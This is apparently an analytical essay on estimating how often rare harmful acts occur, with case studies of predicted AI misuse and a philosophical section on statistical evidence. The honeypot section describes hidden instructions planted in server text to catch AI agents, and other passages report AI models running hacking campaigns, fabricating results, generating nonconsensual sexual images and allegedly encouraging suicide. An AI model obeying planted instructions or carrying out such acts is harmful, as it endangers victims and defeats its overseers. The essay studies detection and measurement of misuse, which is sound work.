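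Armed conflict had kept vaccinators and health workers out of parts of Borno, so surveillance was weakest where the virus was most likely to survive. Official reporting rates still stayed well above target in nearly all districts. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson note that every documented case of prolonged undetected spread occurred where surveillance probably had gaps. An average d can be badly misleading when nobody can observe the places or people that produce the harm.

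Even a long period without detected cases is much better evidence against a common disease than against a rare one. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) calculated that if Australia went five years without detecting a case, it could be 96.9% sure that fewer than one person in 100,000 (about 199 people nationwide) had poliovirus, but only 56.5% sure that fewer than one in a million (about 20 people) did.

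### Estimating the cases on no list

Once some cases are known, investigators can estimate d by comparing two lists. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists first used it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a bank finds 40 customers whom scammers deceived with a cloned voice, and the police separately hear of 30. Twelve people are on both lists. The bank found 12 of the police's 30 victims, or 40%, so if it finds 40% of all victims, its 40 cases imply a total of 100:

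total ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 people, which leaves 42 who are on neither list. Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of an auditor to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden, and capture-recapture can sometimes provide this kind of estimate without such an event.

Capture-recapture requires that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. If victims who complain to their bank also tend to call the police, too many names will match and the estimated total will be too low. With 20 matches instead of 12, the estimate would be 60. In polio surveillance, Nightingale and colleagues found that districts where doctors were better at detecting paralysis also tended to have somewhat better sewage testing (a correlation of 0.28), so treating the two as independent probably makes the system look more sensitive than it is. Capture-recapture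 also can't give an estimate when both lists are empty, as they are when people argue from scale alone.

### Offenders can choose to hide

Unlike a virus, offenders often know how investigators look for them and change their methods accordingly. The vaccine in Israel lowered the detection probability d by accident, whereas offenders keep trying to lower it. A value of d measured last year may therefore be too high this year simply because offenders learned about the measurement.

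The people who hide best are also likely to be the most capable. If the police catch mostly careless offenders, the known cases will make offenders as a group look less skilled than they are. We then can't assume that the unknown cases resemble the known ones, as we reasonably can for most polio infections.

But not every offender wants secrecy. d is close to 1 for a terrorist group that claims responsibility for its attacks, and an extortionist has to tell the victim. People who profit from a crime usually want to repeat it, which gives investigators more chances. If each act independently has a 5% chance of exposing the offender, fifty acts have a 92% chance of exposing them at least once.

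Some harms are also too large to hide, though an offender may be able to hide that anyone caused them. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials noticed the outbreak quickly but blamed restaurant workers' hygiene, and the deliberate poisoning came to light only the following year. So d for an engineered epidemic could be close to 1 if we mean noticing the epidemic, but considerably lower if we mean recognizing the crime.

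A believer can explain any silence by supposing a clever enough offender, but silence can't make the act more likely than it was before, because e^(−dx) is never above 1. If d is zero, silence leaves the estimate unchanged, and the believer has only their original grounds for p.

### Which evidence should move the estimate most

How far a piece of evidence should move our estimate of the rate depends on how much more likely we would be to see it if the rate were high than if it were low. Suppose a million people have a tool, and either one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 of them misuses it in a certain way each year, which makes either 1,000 acts a year or 10.

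| What we learn | Chance if the rate is high | Chance if the rate is low | Effect on the odds of the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect audit of 3,000 random users finds at least one case | 95% | 3% | Multiplies them by 32 |
| There has been at least one prosecution, if 30% of acts lead to one | Over 99.99% | 95% | Multiplies them by 1.05 |
| Another researcher shows that the tool can do it | The same | The same | None |

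Random audits are the best evidence for estimating a rate, followed by stings, leaks, prosecutions, anecdotes and further demonstrations that the act is feasible. The order is different for showing that the act happens at all, because one well-proved prosecution is enough, while an audit of 3,000 people would probably find nobody if the rate were one in 100,000.

Random audits come first because the auditor decides whom to examine, so offenders can't avoid selection by being careful. Those selected may still fool the auditor, and audits for very rare acts have to be impractically large. To rule out a rate above one in a million, even an audit that caught every offender it examined would have to examine three million people and find no offenders.

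In a sting, an investigator offers people the chance to do the act, for example by pretending to sell stolen data. If the investigator makes the same offer to a random sample, the share who accept is probably the best available measure of how many people would do it given an easy opportunity. But most people never get such an offer, so this share can be much higher than p. Police also usually target people they already suspect, and they may help create the crime, as they seem to have done in some terrorism cases.

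Leaks can reveal acts that their perpetrators had hidden. They are most useful when somebody leaks a complete record, because investigators can compare it with the cases they already knew about. If a leaked customer list from a seller of illegal software names 200 buyers, and the police had already identified 10 of them, d for such buyers is about 5%. The list may be forged, or the leaker may have left out friends' names, and even a complete list covers only one seller.

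Prosecutions rank below leaks only as evidence about the rate, since courts check individual cases more thoroughly than leakers do. The number of prosecutions depends on how many acts occur, but also on budgets, laws and what the police choose to pursue. If we know roughly what share of acts ends in court, the number is very informative. In the example with a million users, we would expect about 300 prosecutions at the high rate and 3 at the low one. If we don't know that share, a doubling of prosecutions might only mean that the police hired more investigators.

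Anecdotes are weaker evidence than prosecutions because nobody has checked most of them. They also come from a huge population, and the most alarming ones spread most widely, so a person can hear a new story every week about something that one person in 100 million does. Many may also be retellings of the same story. Anecdotes can still help investigators decide where to look, as the first reports of Tylenol deaths did.

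Feasibility demonstrations come last because feasibility is already a premise of the scale argument. The first demonstration can matter a lot to someone who doubted the act was feasible, because it raises their estimate of how many people can do it. A tenth demonstration repeating it adds almost nothing. However, if researchers publish working instructions, they may raise p itself by helping people who already had the motive.

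## What checks on predicted AI misuse have found

Before anyone had counted cases, people knew that several kinds of AI misuse were possible and predicted that they would happen. Researchers, companies and police have since looked for cases, so we can compare the predictions with what they found.

### Suicide among ChatGPT users

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used a version of the scale argument in an interview in September 2025. He said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that, if 10% of them use ChatGPT, roughly 1,500 people a week may have talked to it and killed themselves anyway. Fortune reported the estimate alongside World Health Organization data, which put suicides at about 720,000 a year, or nearly 14,000 a week.

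The 10% figure is less certain than the 15,000. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, roughly a tenth of humanity, so the estimate assumes that people who die by suicide are as likely as everyone else to use it. But even if the estimate were 500 times too high, we would still expect three such deaths a week, so Altman could be almost certain that some users die by suicide. The scale argument is unusually strong here because health authorities have counted suicides for decades, so nobody had to guess whether a new tool would tempt someone to do something new.

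It is much harder to say how many of these people had told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts, or how many of them a better reply would have saved.

A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. This does not confirm Altman's estimate of 1,500, even though the number is much larger.

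However, OpenAI counted people who showed signs of risk, while Altman estimated deaths. Most people who plan suicide do not die by it. If 1,500 users a week died, there would be one death for every 800 of the 1.2 million users who showed signs, but OpenAI could have found the same 1.2 million if 150 or 5,000 users a week died. To check Altman's estimate, a researcher would have to take a sample of people who died by suicide and find out how many had used ChatGPT and what they had told it.

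OpenAI's 0.15% figure doesn't help answer that question. If the 1,500 people were no more likely than other users to have such a conversation in their last week, only about two of them would have had one. The true number is surely much higher, because people close to suicide are more likely to write about it, but we can't infer from the 0.15% whether the number is 50 or 1,000.

OpenAI also warned that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the conversations that matter. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

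The same could be true of the 1.2 million. If the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the users who showed no signs, about 800,000 of those cases would be false positives and 400,000 would be real. If it instead flagged no one wrongly but missed half of the real cases, the true number would be 2.4 million. OpenAI did not publish these error rates, and said its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

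Individual cases have become known mostly because families found the conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper had reported a death after conversations with a different chatbot. A case like Raine's can establish that someone discussed suicide with ChatGPT and then died. Whether ChatGPT contributed to the death is a separate question that can't be answered from Altman's arithmetic or OpenAI's percentage.

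### Eight possible AI hackers in eight million attempts

In February 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois showed that an AI agent could break into test websites on its own. Hackers had obvious reasons to want such a tool, since it could save them a lot of work and they could reuse it. But the research showed only that such attacks were possible, and nobody knew how many real attackers were using AI agents.

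Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, tried to find out with decoy servers that they had deliberately left vulnerable. Security researchers call these honeypots. Automated programs attack such servers constantly, so the difficulty was to tell an AI agent from ordinary attack software and from a person at a keyboard. The researchers, who did the work with the research organization Palisade, used two tests:

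1. They hid written instructions in the text that the server sends to visitors. Ordinary attack software can't understand these, but an AI agent may follow them. So may a curious human.
2. They measured how quickly the visitor replied. In laboratory tests, AI agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts. Eight followed the hidden instructions, or about one possible AI agent per million attempts. At least one of the eight was probably a person, because the replies often took more than ten seconds.

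By December 2025, the website for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* listed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible AI agents, only three of which had passed both tests. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been seven attackers or fewer. If the rate had stayed the same since January, there would have been about eight new possible agents. There were six, so the data showed no sign that AI hackers were becoming more common.

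By then, though, they had already been used in a serious attack.

### From one espionage campaign to common use

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into organizations' computers. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attack to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

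This happened about 19 months after the Illinois demonstration. Palisade's honeypots were unlikely to detect the group because it had chosen particular targets and had no reason to attack a random weak server. Reworr and Volkov had warned that their method would miss attackers of this kind. The method also depends on AI agents obeying hidden instructions, which developers increasingly train models not to do. The honeypots' detection probability, d, may therefore have fallen while the number of AI hackers rose, which would leave the count about the same.

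Anthropic could detect the attack because it could see what the attackers asked Claude to do. But it can only see how people use Claude, and one campaign doesn't show how many others there are.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a compromise of Mexican government and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers combined Claude with OpenAI's models. In September, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the methods it had seen in the espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. One Russian-linked group had targeted more than 20 organizations. Anthropic cautions that it chose its most notable cases, so we can't infer from them what typical misuse looks like.

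The clearest evidence of how quickly attackers can now adopt a new tool comes from ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to test the security of computer systems. A Chinese developer released it in July 2026, saying it was for authorized testing. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminals and spies were using it by late August. Confirmed misuse therefore came one or two months after the tool became available, compared with 19 months for the earlier attack. The two delays don't start from quite the same point, because the Illinois researchers had only demonstrated an ability, whereas the developer of ARTEX gave everyone a finished program.

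The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) linked the program to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which hackers took personal information about some 67,000 people. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies were already circulating. In November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had misused it. These include Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that US agencies blame for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024.

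The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (December 5, 2026) described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks. "Super intelligence" is the FBI's term here for the AI systems involved. So by the end of 2026, showing that people use AI agents for hacking does not require the scale argument.

### How much hacking involves AI

There is still no good estimate of how common these attacks are. By early November 2026, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. The FBI thinks the total number of installations is probably much higher, because many are on private networks. But some installations presumably belong to security staff testing their own systems, so there could be fewer than 1,600 attackers.

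Counts of banned accounts have a similar problem. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. If Claude had 50 million users (an invented figure), that would be one account in 60,000. The true rate of misuse could be much higher if most hackers escaped notice, or somewhat lower if a few people each opened dozens of accounts. The count also leaves out everyone who used another company's model. The FBI reports that attackers who use ARTEX mostly run it on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, so Anthropic would have few records of them.

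Victims of a cyberattack usually can't see which tools the attacker used. In May 2026, the security company Sophos found an attacker who had about a dozen AI agents writing and testing malicious software. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that this case was unusual because the attacker had left the whole system on a device that Sophos could examine. In many other incidents, the use of AI leaves no visible trace, and Sophos concludes that there are probably more AI-assisted attacks than any security company can prove.

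That conclusion is reasonable, but we can't tell how much higher without an estimate of d. Mittelsteadt and colleagues said in May 2026 that policymakers lacked an empirical basis for assessing the threat. They expect detection to get harder as attackers divide the work among several companies' models, because no single company will see enough to recognize an attack.

According to Greig's *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026), Microsoft considers the most reliable sign of ARTEX to be a burst of many different requests, with quick changes when one fails. Fast replies can rule out a person typing, but they don't distinguish an AI agent from older software, since Reworr and Volkov found that most ordinary attack programs also replied in under 1.7 seconds. Investigators also need to look for varied requests and changes of approach to tell the two apart.

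*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes honeypots that identify which AI model is behind an attack. The honeypots require the attacker to write something, such as a note explaining a change to the system, before giving it what it seems to want. Models write such notes in different styles, and in tests with 15 models, the method identified the right one about 90% of the time. Agents still left useful clues when the researchers told them to hide their identity. This method could eventually provide better counts of attackers, but only of those that engage with the honeypots.

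Investigators can also see AI misuse where there is none. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced what looked like the first AI-powered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Sophos notes that it was most likely an academic experiment that no criminal had used. A series of outages hit Microsoft, several banks and the US aviation authority in mid-November 2026, around the time of the FBI's first warning about ARTEX. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found that officials had not connected any of these outages to ARTEX. People who have just learned that a kind of attack is real readily blame it for unrelated events.

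The reported size of an attack can also depend on a few words. The FBI's November document says that one attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers of the software company ConnectWise. The version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those customers. A count of break-ins could therefore differ by more than 2,000 depending on the version used.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as AI running an attack. In mid-2026 Sophos still considered fully autonomous campaigns unconfirmed at scale, although it accepted Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign. These positions are compatible because people chose the targets and approved the main steps in that campaign. Someone who predicted in early 2025 that hackers would soon give most of the work to AI agents was right, but this evidence doesn't confirm that AI would carry out large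 numbers of attacks without any human direction.

### Election deepfakes

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published a survey of almost 1,500 experts, who ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum pointed to the spread of AI-generated content and the roughly three billion people due to vote in that period. Many people could make fake recordings of politicians (deepfakes), and plenty of them wanted to influence an election.

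Somebody has already used AI voice cloning to try to influence an election. Cheap voice-cloning services became widely available in early 2023. That September, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, people shared a recording in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had produced it. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary.

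Counts of AI-generated election content did not show the flood that many people had feared. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI-generated content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election, and 11 during the French and European elections combined. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They thought someone could have made equally misleading content without AI in most of the other cases.

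This last finding probably explains most of the gap between the forecasts and the counts. A person who wants to mislead voters can put a false caption on an old photograph, which takes a minute and needs no new technology. AI therefore made people better at something they could already do well enough, without giving them many new reasons to do it.

All of these counts could be too low. Fact-checkers look at only some of what people post, they can't easily see private messages, and they may not recognize a good fake. Meta also had a reason to play down the problem. Still, if the measured share is less than 1%, the true share could be large only if d were much lower for AI fakes than for other misinformation.

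In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator refused about 590,000 requests for pictures of the main candidates and President Biden. This is good evidence that many people wanted such pictures, but it could easily lead people to overestimate attempts to deceive voters, since most of the requests may have been for jokes.

In the best-known case of 2025, a fake news broadcast showed the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race days before the October election. Connolly won with 63% of the vote, so the video evidently did not change the result. Political parties have also begun to publish AI-generated videos under their own names. In October 2025, the campaign committee of the US Senate Republicans published one of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, the Budapest branch of the governing party, Fidesz, published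 an AI-generated scene of a soldier's execution.

These anecdotes can't show whether the share of AI fakes has grown since 2024. We also can't assume that the low counts of 2024 still applied to the 2026 elections, including the US midterms in November, because convincing videos had become much easier to make. To compare the years fairly, researchers would need to repeat the same counts, such as the AI-generated share of all misinformation that fact-checkers identified.

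### Sexual deepfakes

The same technology has a much more common harmful use. In late 2017, an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. The tool was misused from the start and takes its name from that user. In 2019, the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as pornography made without the subject's consent.

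Anyone able to make these videos could have made political ones instead, but few did, so the difference must come mostly from motive. Sexual interest, revenge and bullying are common motives, and a person can act on them alone and in private, in a few minutes with a modern app. Few people want to influence an election badly enough to fake a video.

Surveys suggest that a small but substantial share of people have been victims of sexual deepfakes or have made or used them against others. In a study published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. About 2.2% said that someone had made or used sexual deepfakes of them, and 1.8% admitted to making or using them of someone else. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, an American child-protection organization, about 6% of teenagers said they had been victims.

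Some of these answers are surely mistakes or jokes, as with the American women who reported both a pregnancy and virginity. That survey had a false-report rate of around 0.8%, and an error of the same size here would still leave more than half of the 1.8% who admitted making the images. Surveys also miss cases, because people are reluctant to admit such behavior and many victims never learn that the images exist.

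The best measurement comes from a random sample of images posted by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around New Year 2026, users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over eleven days and estimated that about three million of the total were sexualized, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

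With a sample this large, chance could have changed the total by only about 1%. A bigger uncertainty is that some of the images the group counted may have shown people who had consented, or people who don't exist. But even if only one image in a hundred showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 30,000 images in eleven days. The scale argument was right that some people would make such images, but anyone who assumed that only a tiny fraction would do it badly underestimated how common it would be.

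### Mass-casualty attacks

As of December 2026, no government or AI company has publicly confirmed a mass-casualty attack with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon in which AI gave the attackers an ability they would otherwise have lacked.

Attackers are confirmed to have used chatbots before conventional attacks. Police in Las Vegas said a man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel on January 1, 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning it. The explosion injured seven people, and only the attacker died. According to federal investigators, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also consulted an AI chatbot. After a shooting killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about violence.

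The attacker who caused mass casualties in Tumbler Ridge had used AI, but that doesn't show that AI made the attack possible. People carried out shootings and bombings long before chatbots existed. More than a billion people use AI, so some attackers will have used it simply because they use it routinely. To show that AI increased the danger, investigators would need evidence that it gave an attacker important help that the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere.

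Some people have at least tried to misuse AI in more dangerous fields. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists seven areas in which the company had disrupted activity since December 2025, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development. None of the reported cases in those two areas involved the company's most capable models. The cases are evidence that p is above zero for some early steps, but a disrupted conversation is far less than an attack, and the person may not have intended one.

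The absence of a confirmed attack is weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT has been available for four years. The top of Righetti's range for a hypothetical AI coach is a yearly chance of almost 13% that someone deliberately causes an epidemic. At that rate, there would still be a 57% chance of four years without one. At a yearly rate of 0.15%, that chance would be more than 99%. Four years without an attack should therefore raise the odds of the low rate relative to the high one by a factor of less than two. The most capable models are much newer than ChatGPT, so the absence of an attack is even weaker evidence about them.

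The record does not support the claim that somebody must already be using AI to try to start an epidemic. The successful predictions about hacking and sexual deepfakes are weak evidence for it, because hardly any of the people who want money or sexual images also want to start an epidemic.

### The cases compared

The last column gives the delay between the tool's first public demonstration or release and the first confirmed case. That delay includes both the time until someone did the act and the time others then took to discover it, and for most of these acts nobody can separate the two.

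| Predicted act | People or occasions | Motive | How cases came to light | Finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after talking to ChatGPT | 800 million weekly users in late 2025 | Personal distress, which existed before the tool | Families, lawsuits and company records | Some deaths almost certain; the 1,500 a week is unconfirmed | 33 months to the Raine lawsuit |
| Hacking mostly run by AI agents | Number of attackers unknown; 8.1 million attempts on decoys by January 2025 | Money and espionage | AI companies' records, security firms and the FBI | Rare on decoys in 2025; confirmed among many kinds of attacker in 2026 | 19 months; one or two months for ARTEX |
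| Election deepfakes | Anyone with a consumer AI tool | Political gain, though simpler tricks also work | Fact-checkers, journalists and platforms | Real, but under 1% of misinformation in Meta's 2024 count | About eight months after cheap voice cloning |
| Sexual deepfakes | Anyone with a photograph and an app | Sexual interest, revenge and bullying | Public posts, surveys and a random sample | Common; about three million sexualized images from one chatbot in eleven days | None |
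| Mass-casualty attack that AI made possible | More than a billion AI users, of whom very few have the other means | Very rare | Police, intelligence agencies and health authorities | No publicly confirmed case | None confirmed after four years |

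## Whether a high probability is enough for belief

Suppose we know both N and p, and the chance of at least one act is 99%. One person concludes that somebody is doing it, while another says only that somebody very probably is. They agree on the probability but disagree about whether it is enough for belief.

Courts have faced similar questions. In February 1941 a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver into a parked car and didn't stop. The driver hadn't seen whose bus it was, but sued Rapid Transit, the only company that ran a line on that street. A civil claim normally has to be only more likely true than false, and this one was, but the driver lost at trial and on appeal. The appeal judge accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favored the driver, but wrote, "This was not enough." In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith uses the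 case to argue that proof requires something besides probability.

Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence. In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak distinguishes credence from belief by what happens when a claim turns out to be false. Someone who believed the claim has to admit a mistake, but someone who gave it a 95% chance does not.

### Belief above a threshold

The simplest view, called the Lockean thesis after the philosopher John Locke, is that we may believe something whenever our credence in it is high enough. If the threshold is 95%, we may believe that somebody does the act once the expected count reaches 3.

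The best-known problem for this view is the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Take a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one guaranteed winner. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so a Lockean may believe of each ticket that it will lose, and may also believe that one ticket will win. These 101 beliefs can't all be true. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold t below 100%, the problem returns once the lottery has more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. With a threshold of 99.9%, it returns once there are more than 1,000 tickets.

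The scale argument leads to the same conflict. If each of a million people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing the act, the chance that somebody does it is 99.995%, and the chance that any particular person doesn't is 99.999%. A Lockean may therefore believe that somebody does it and also believe, of each of the million people, that this person doesn't.

These beliefs produce an outright contradiction only if believing A and believing B always entitles us to believe "A and B". Lockeans reject this principle with good reason. A careful historian can believe every sentence in a long book and still expect the book to contain a mistake, because many small risks of error add up to a large one. Anyone who accepts the scale argument already thinks that small chances add up in this way. The drawback is that Lockeans must hold a set of beliefs while knowing that they can't all be true.

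### A crowd that mostly did not pay

The Lockean thesis has more trouble with claims about particular people. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined an event where most of the audience had got in without paying. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version with 1,000 people in a stadium, only ten of whom bought tickets. Suppose the organizers sue John, knowing only that he was there. There is a 99% chance that he didn't pay, yet it seems wrong for a court to find against him on that fact alone. If that were enough, the organizers could win the same case against everyone in the stadium, including the ten who paid. But if the organizers had a video that seemed to show John climbing the fence, a court could reasonably rely on it, even if such videos were misleading one time in 100.

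Buchak compares two accidents. In the first, a blue bus hits a car, and the Blue Bus Company operates 80% of the blue buses in the city. In the second, two companies operate equal numbers of green buses, and a witness who is right 75% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company. A court could plausibly find against the company only in the second case. Buchak thinks that this is also the only case in which we should believe that the company's bus was responsible. A different probability threshold wouldn't explain this difference, because the probability is lower in the second case.

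Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments, so it isn't peculiar to philosophers. But courts don't always share it. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that they commonly accept statistics in lawsuits over toxic substances. Some courts have convicted people on little more than a match between crime-scene DNA and a database profile. The law review article *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that epistemic reasons unrelated to accuracy don't straightforwardly imply that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility.

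The verdict on John is therefore a strong intuition that still needs an explanation. Philosophers have proposed several, and we can test the scale argument against each.

### Whether we would have believed it anyway

Enoch and colleagues explain the intuition with a condition called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not hold it if it were false.

They compare two people with losing lottery tickets. One had a one-in-a-million chance of winning and believes, because of the odds, that the ticket lost. The other had a one-in-a-thousand chance but has seen different winning numbers in the newspaper. Newspapers occasionally misprint numbers, so suppose this person's chance of having won is now also one in a million. Only the newspaper reader seems to know that the ticket lost. If that ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers, whereas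 the other ticket's odds would have been the same even if it had won.

John's case is like that of the ticket when the only evidence is the odds. If John had been one of the ten people who paid, 990 others would still have climbed in, and a court that relied on the figures would still have found against him.

A scale argument based only on N and an assumed p also fails this test, even when it concludes only that somebody does the act. Joel Best's friends would have been just as sure that strangers poison Halloween candy if no stranger ever had. But the belief that somebody was murdered in France last year is sensitive, because a year without a murder would have been big enough news to reach us. The belief that hackers use AI agents is also sensitive for people who hold it because investigators have found cases.

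However, a belief can fail this test and still be reasonable. We can be sure there will be a murder in France next year, although we would be just as sure today if there weren't going to be one. Enoch and colleagues claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one if all else is equal, not that knowledge requires sensitivity.

Smith also objects that whether evidence is sensitive can depend on facts that nobody in court knows. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and only one of them has paid. Joe is one of the 100, and there is no other evidence against him. If Joe is a thief who went in only because he saw others looting, then without the theft he would have gone home with no television, and the evidence against him would not exist. The evidence is then sensitive to his guilt, but it still seems wrong to convict him on it. A truthful witness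 might have been ready to tell the same story even if it were false. That testimony isn't sensitive, but a court can still reasonably believe it. So sensitivity doesn't separate good verdicts from bad ones very well.

### Whether a mistake would need explaining

Smith's alternative is normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given the evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If a witness says that Joe stole a television and he didn't, something must explain the false testimony. Perhaps the witness lied or mistook Joe for someone else. If we rely on the fact that 99 of the 100 people were thieves and Joe turns out to be innocent, there is nothing to explain, because one of them had to be the person who paid.

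This works well for Joe, but it is much harder to apply to the claim that somebody in a large population does an act. One way to apply it is to treat people's choices like coin flips. Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, asks whether we may believe that 100 fair coins won't all land heads. Every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, and none needs more explanation than any other. Smith tentatively concludes that we may believe only that 100 heads is extremely unlikely. If people are like coins, we may likewise believe only that a year in which everybody happens to refrain is extremely unlikely, and no N is large enough to justify believing that somebody acts.

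Smith acknowledges that this may be too skeptical. Random errors in measuring instruments behave much like the number of heads in a series of coin flips, so a theory this strict might also imply that we aren't justified in believing what a thermometer shows.

The other way is to say that people normally refrain from terrible acts and that any exception needs an explanation. This seems more realistic, but it has a stranger result. Smith argues in *What Else Justification Could Be* that we may believe that an apparently healthy person won't soon have a fatal heart attack, because a heart attack would need a special explanation. If we may combine such beliefs, we may also believe that nobody in an arbitrarily large group of apparently healthy people will soon have one. Smith doesn't find this result clearly disastrous, but stays neutral on whether we may combine beliefs, partly because of it.

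For harmful acts, the result does look disastrous. By the same reasoning, we could believe of each person in France that they won't commit a murder next year, and combine these into the belief that nobody there will. *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* presents a separate counterexample and concludes that normic support cannot even explain our reluctance to rely on statistics alone in court.

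Smith's question, whether the absence of an act would need explaining, is still useful. If somebody scattered $100 bills over a busy pavement and all of them were still there a week later, we would look for an explanation, perhaps that the bills were fake or a guard was watching. If a Halloween passes without a stranger poisoning a child, there is nothing to explain. The opportunity is equally easy in both cases, but most passers-by would want the money, while hardly anyone wants to poison a child. When the absence of an act would be puzzling, we usually know of a common motive for the act, which is good evidence that p isn't tiny.

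### Evidence connected to the act

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, proposes that people feel such cases lack a causal connection between the evidence and the fact. Suppose a taxi causes an accident at night, and six of the ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. The number of red taxis wouldn't explain why a red one caused the accident. But if a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why the witness thinks so. Evidence can also concern a cause of the fact. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain why one of them caused an accident.

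In another of Thomson's examples, Tice and Simonson each go out to kill Summers, and neither knows about the other. They fire at the same moment, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five, and a single pellet kills Summers. There is a 95% chance that it came from Tice's gun, but Thomson expects us to be uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder. Nobody doubts that one of the two killed Summers. The wound is an effect of the shooting, so it is good evidence that somebody hit him, but it doesn't help us decide who.

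Statistics can also meet Thomson's condition. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, this suggests that the employer discriminates, which would also explain why it rejected a particular applicant. Past corporate frauds are evidence of causes that still operate, such as bonuses that depend on reported profits. These causes would help to explain new frauds, so the record of past frauds is causally connected evidence that some companies are cheating now, though it wouldn't show that a particular company is.

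A scale argument can therefore meet Thomson's condition if its p comes from a record of similar acts. If p is just an assumption, the only evidence is that many people have access, and access alone would explain how someone did the act but not why.

### Lotteries without a guaranteed winner

When a lottery's organizers draw the winner from the tickets they sold, we can know that some ticket will win, even if we can't know that a particular ticket will lose. This doesn't support the scale argument, because no rule requires a population to contain an offender. A closer comparison is a lottery in which players choose their own numbers and the jackpot rolls over if nobody has the right ones. If each ticket has a one in 40 million chance and people buy 120 million tickets with independently chosen numbers, the expected number of winning tickets is 3. There is then a 95% chance of at least one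 winner, but nobody should announce that there is a winner before checking.

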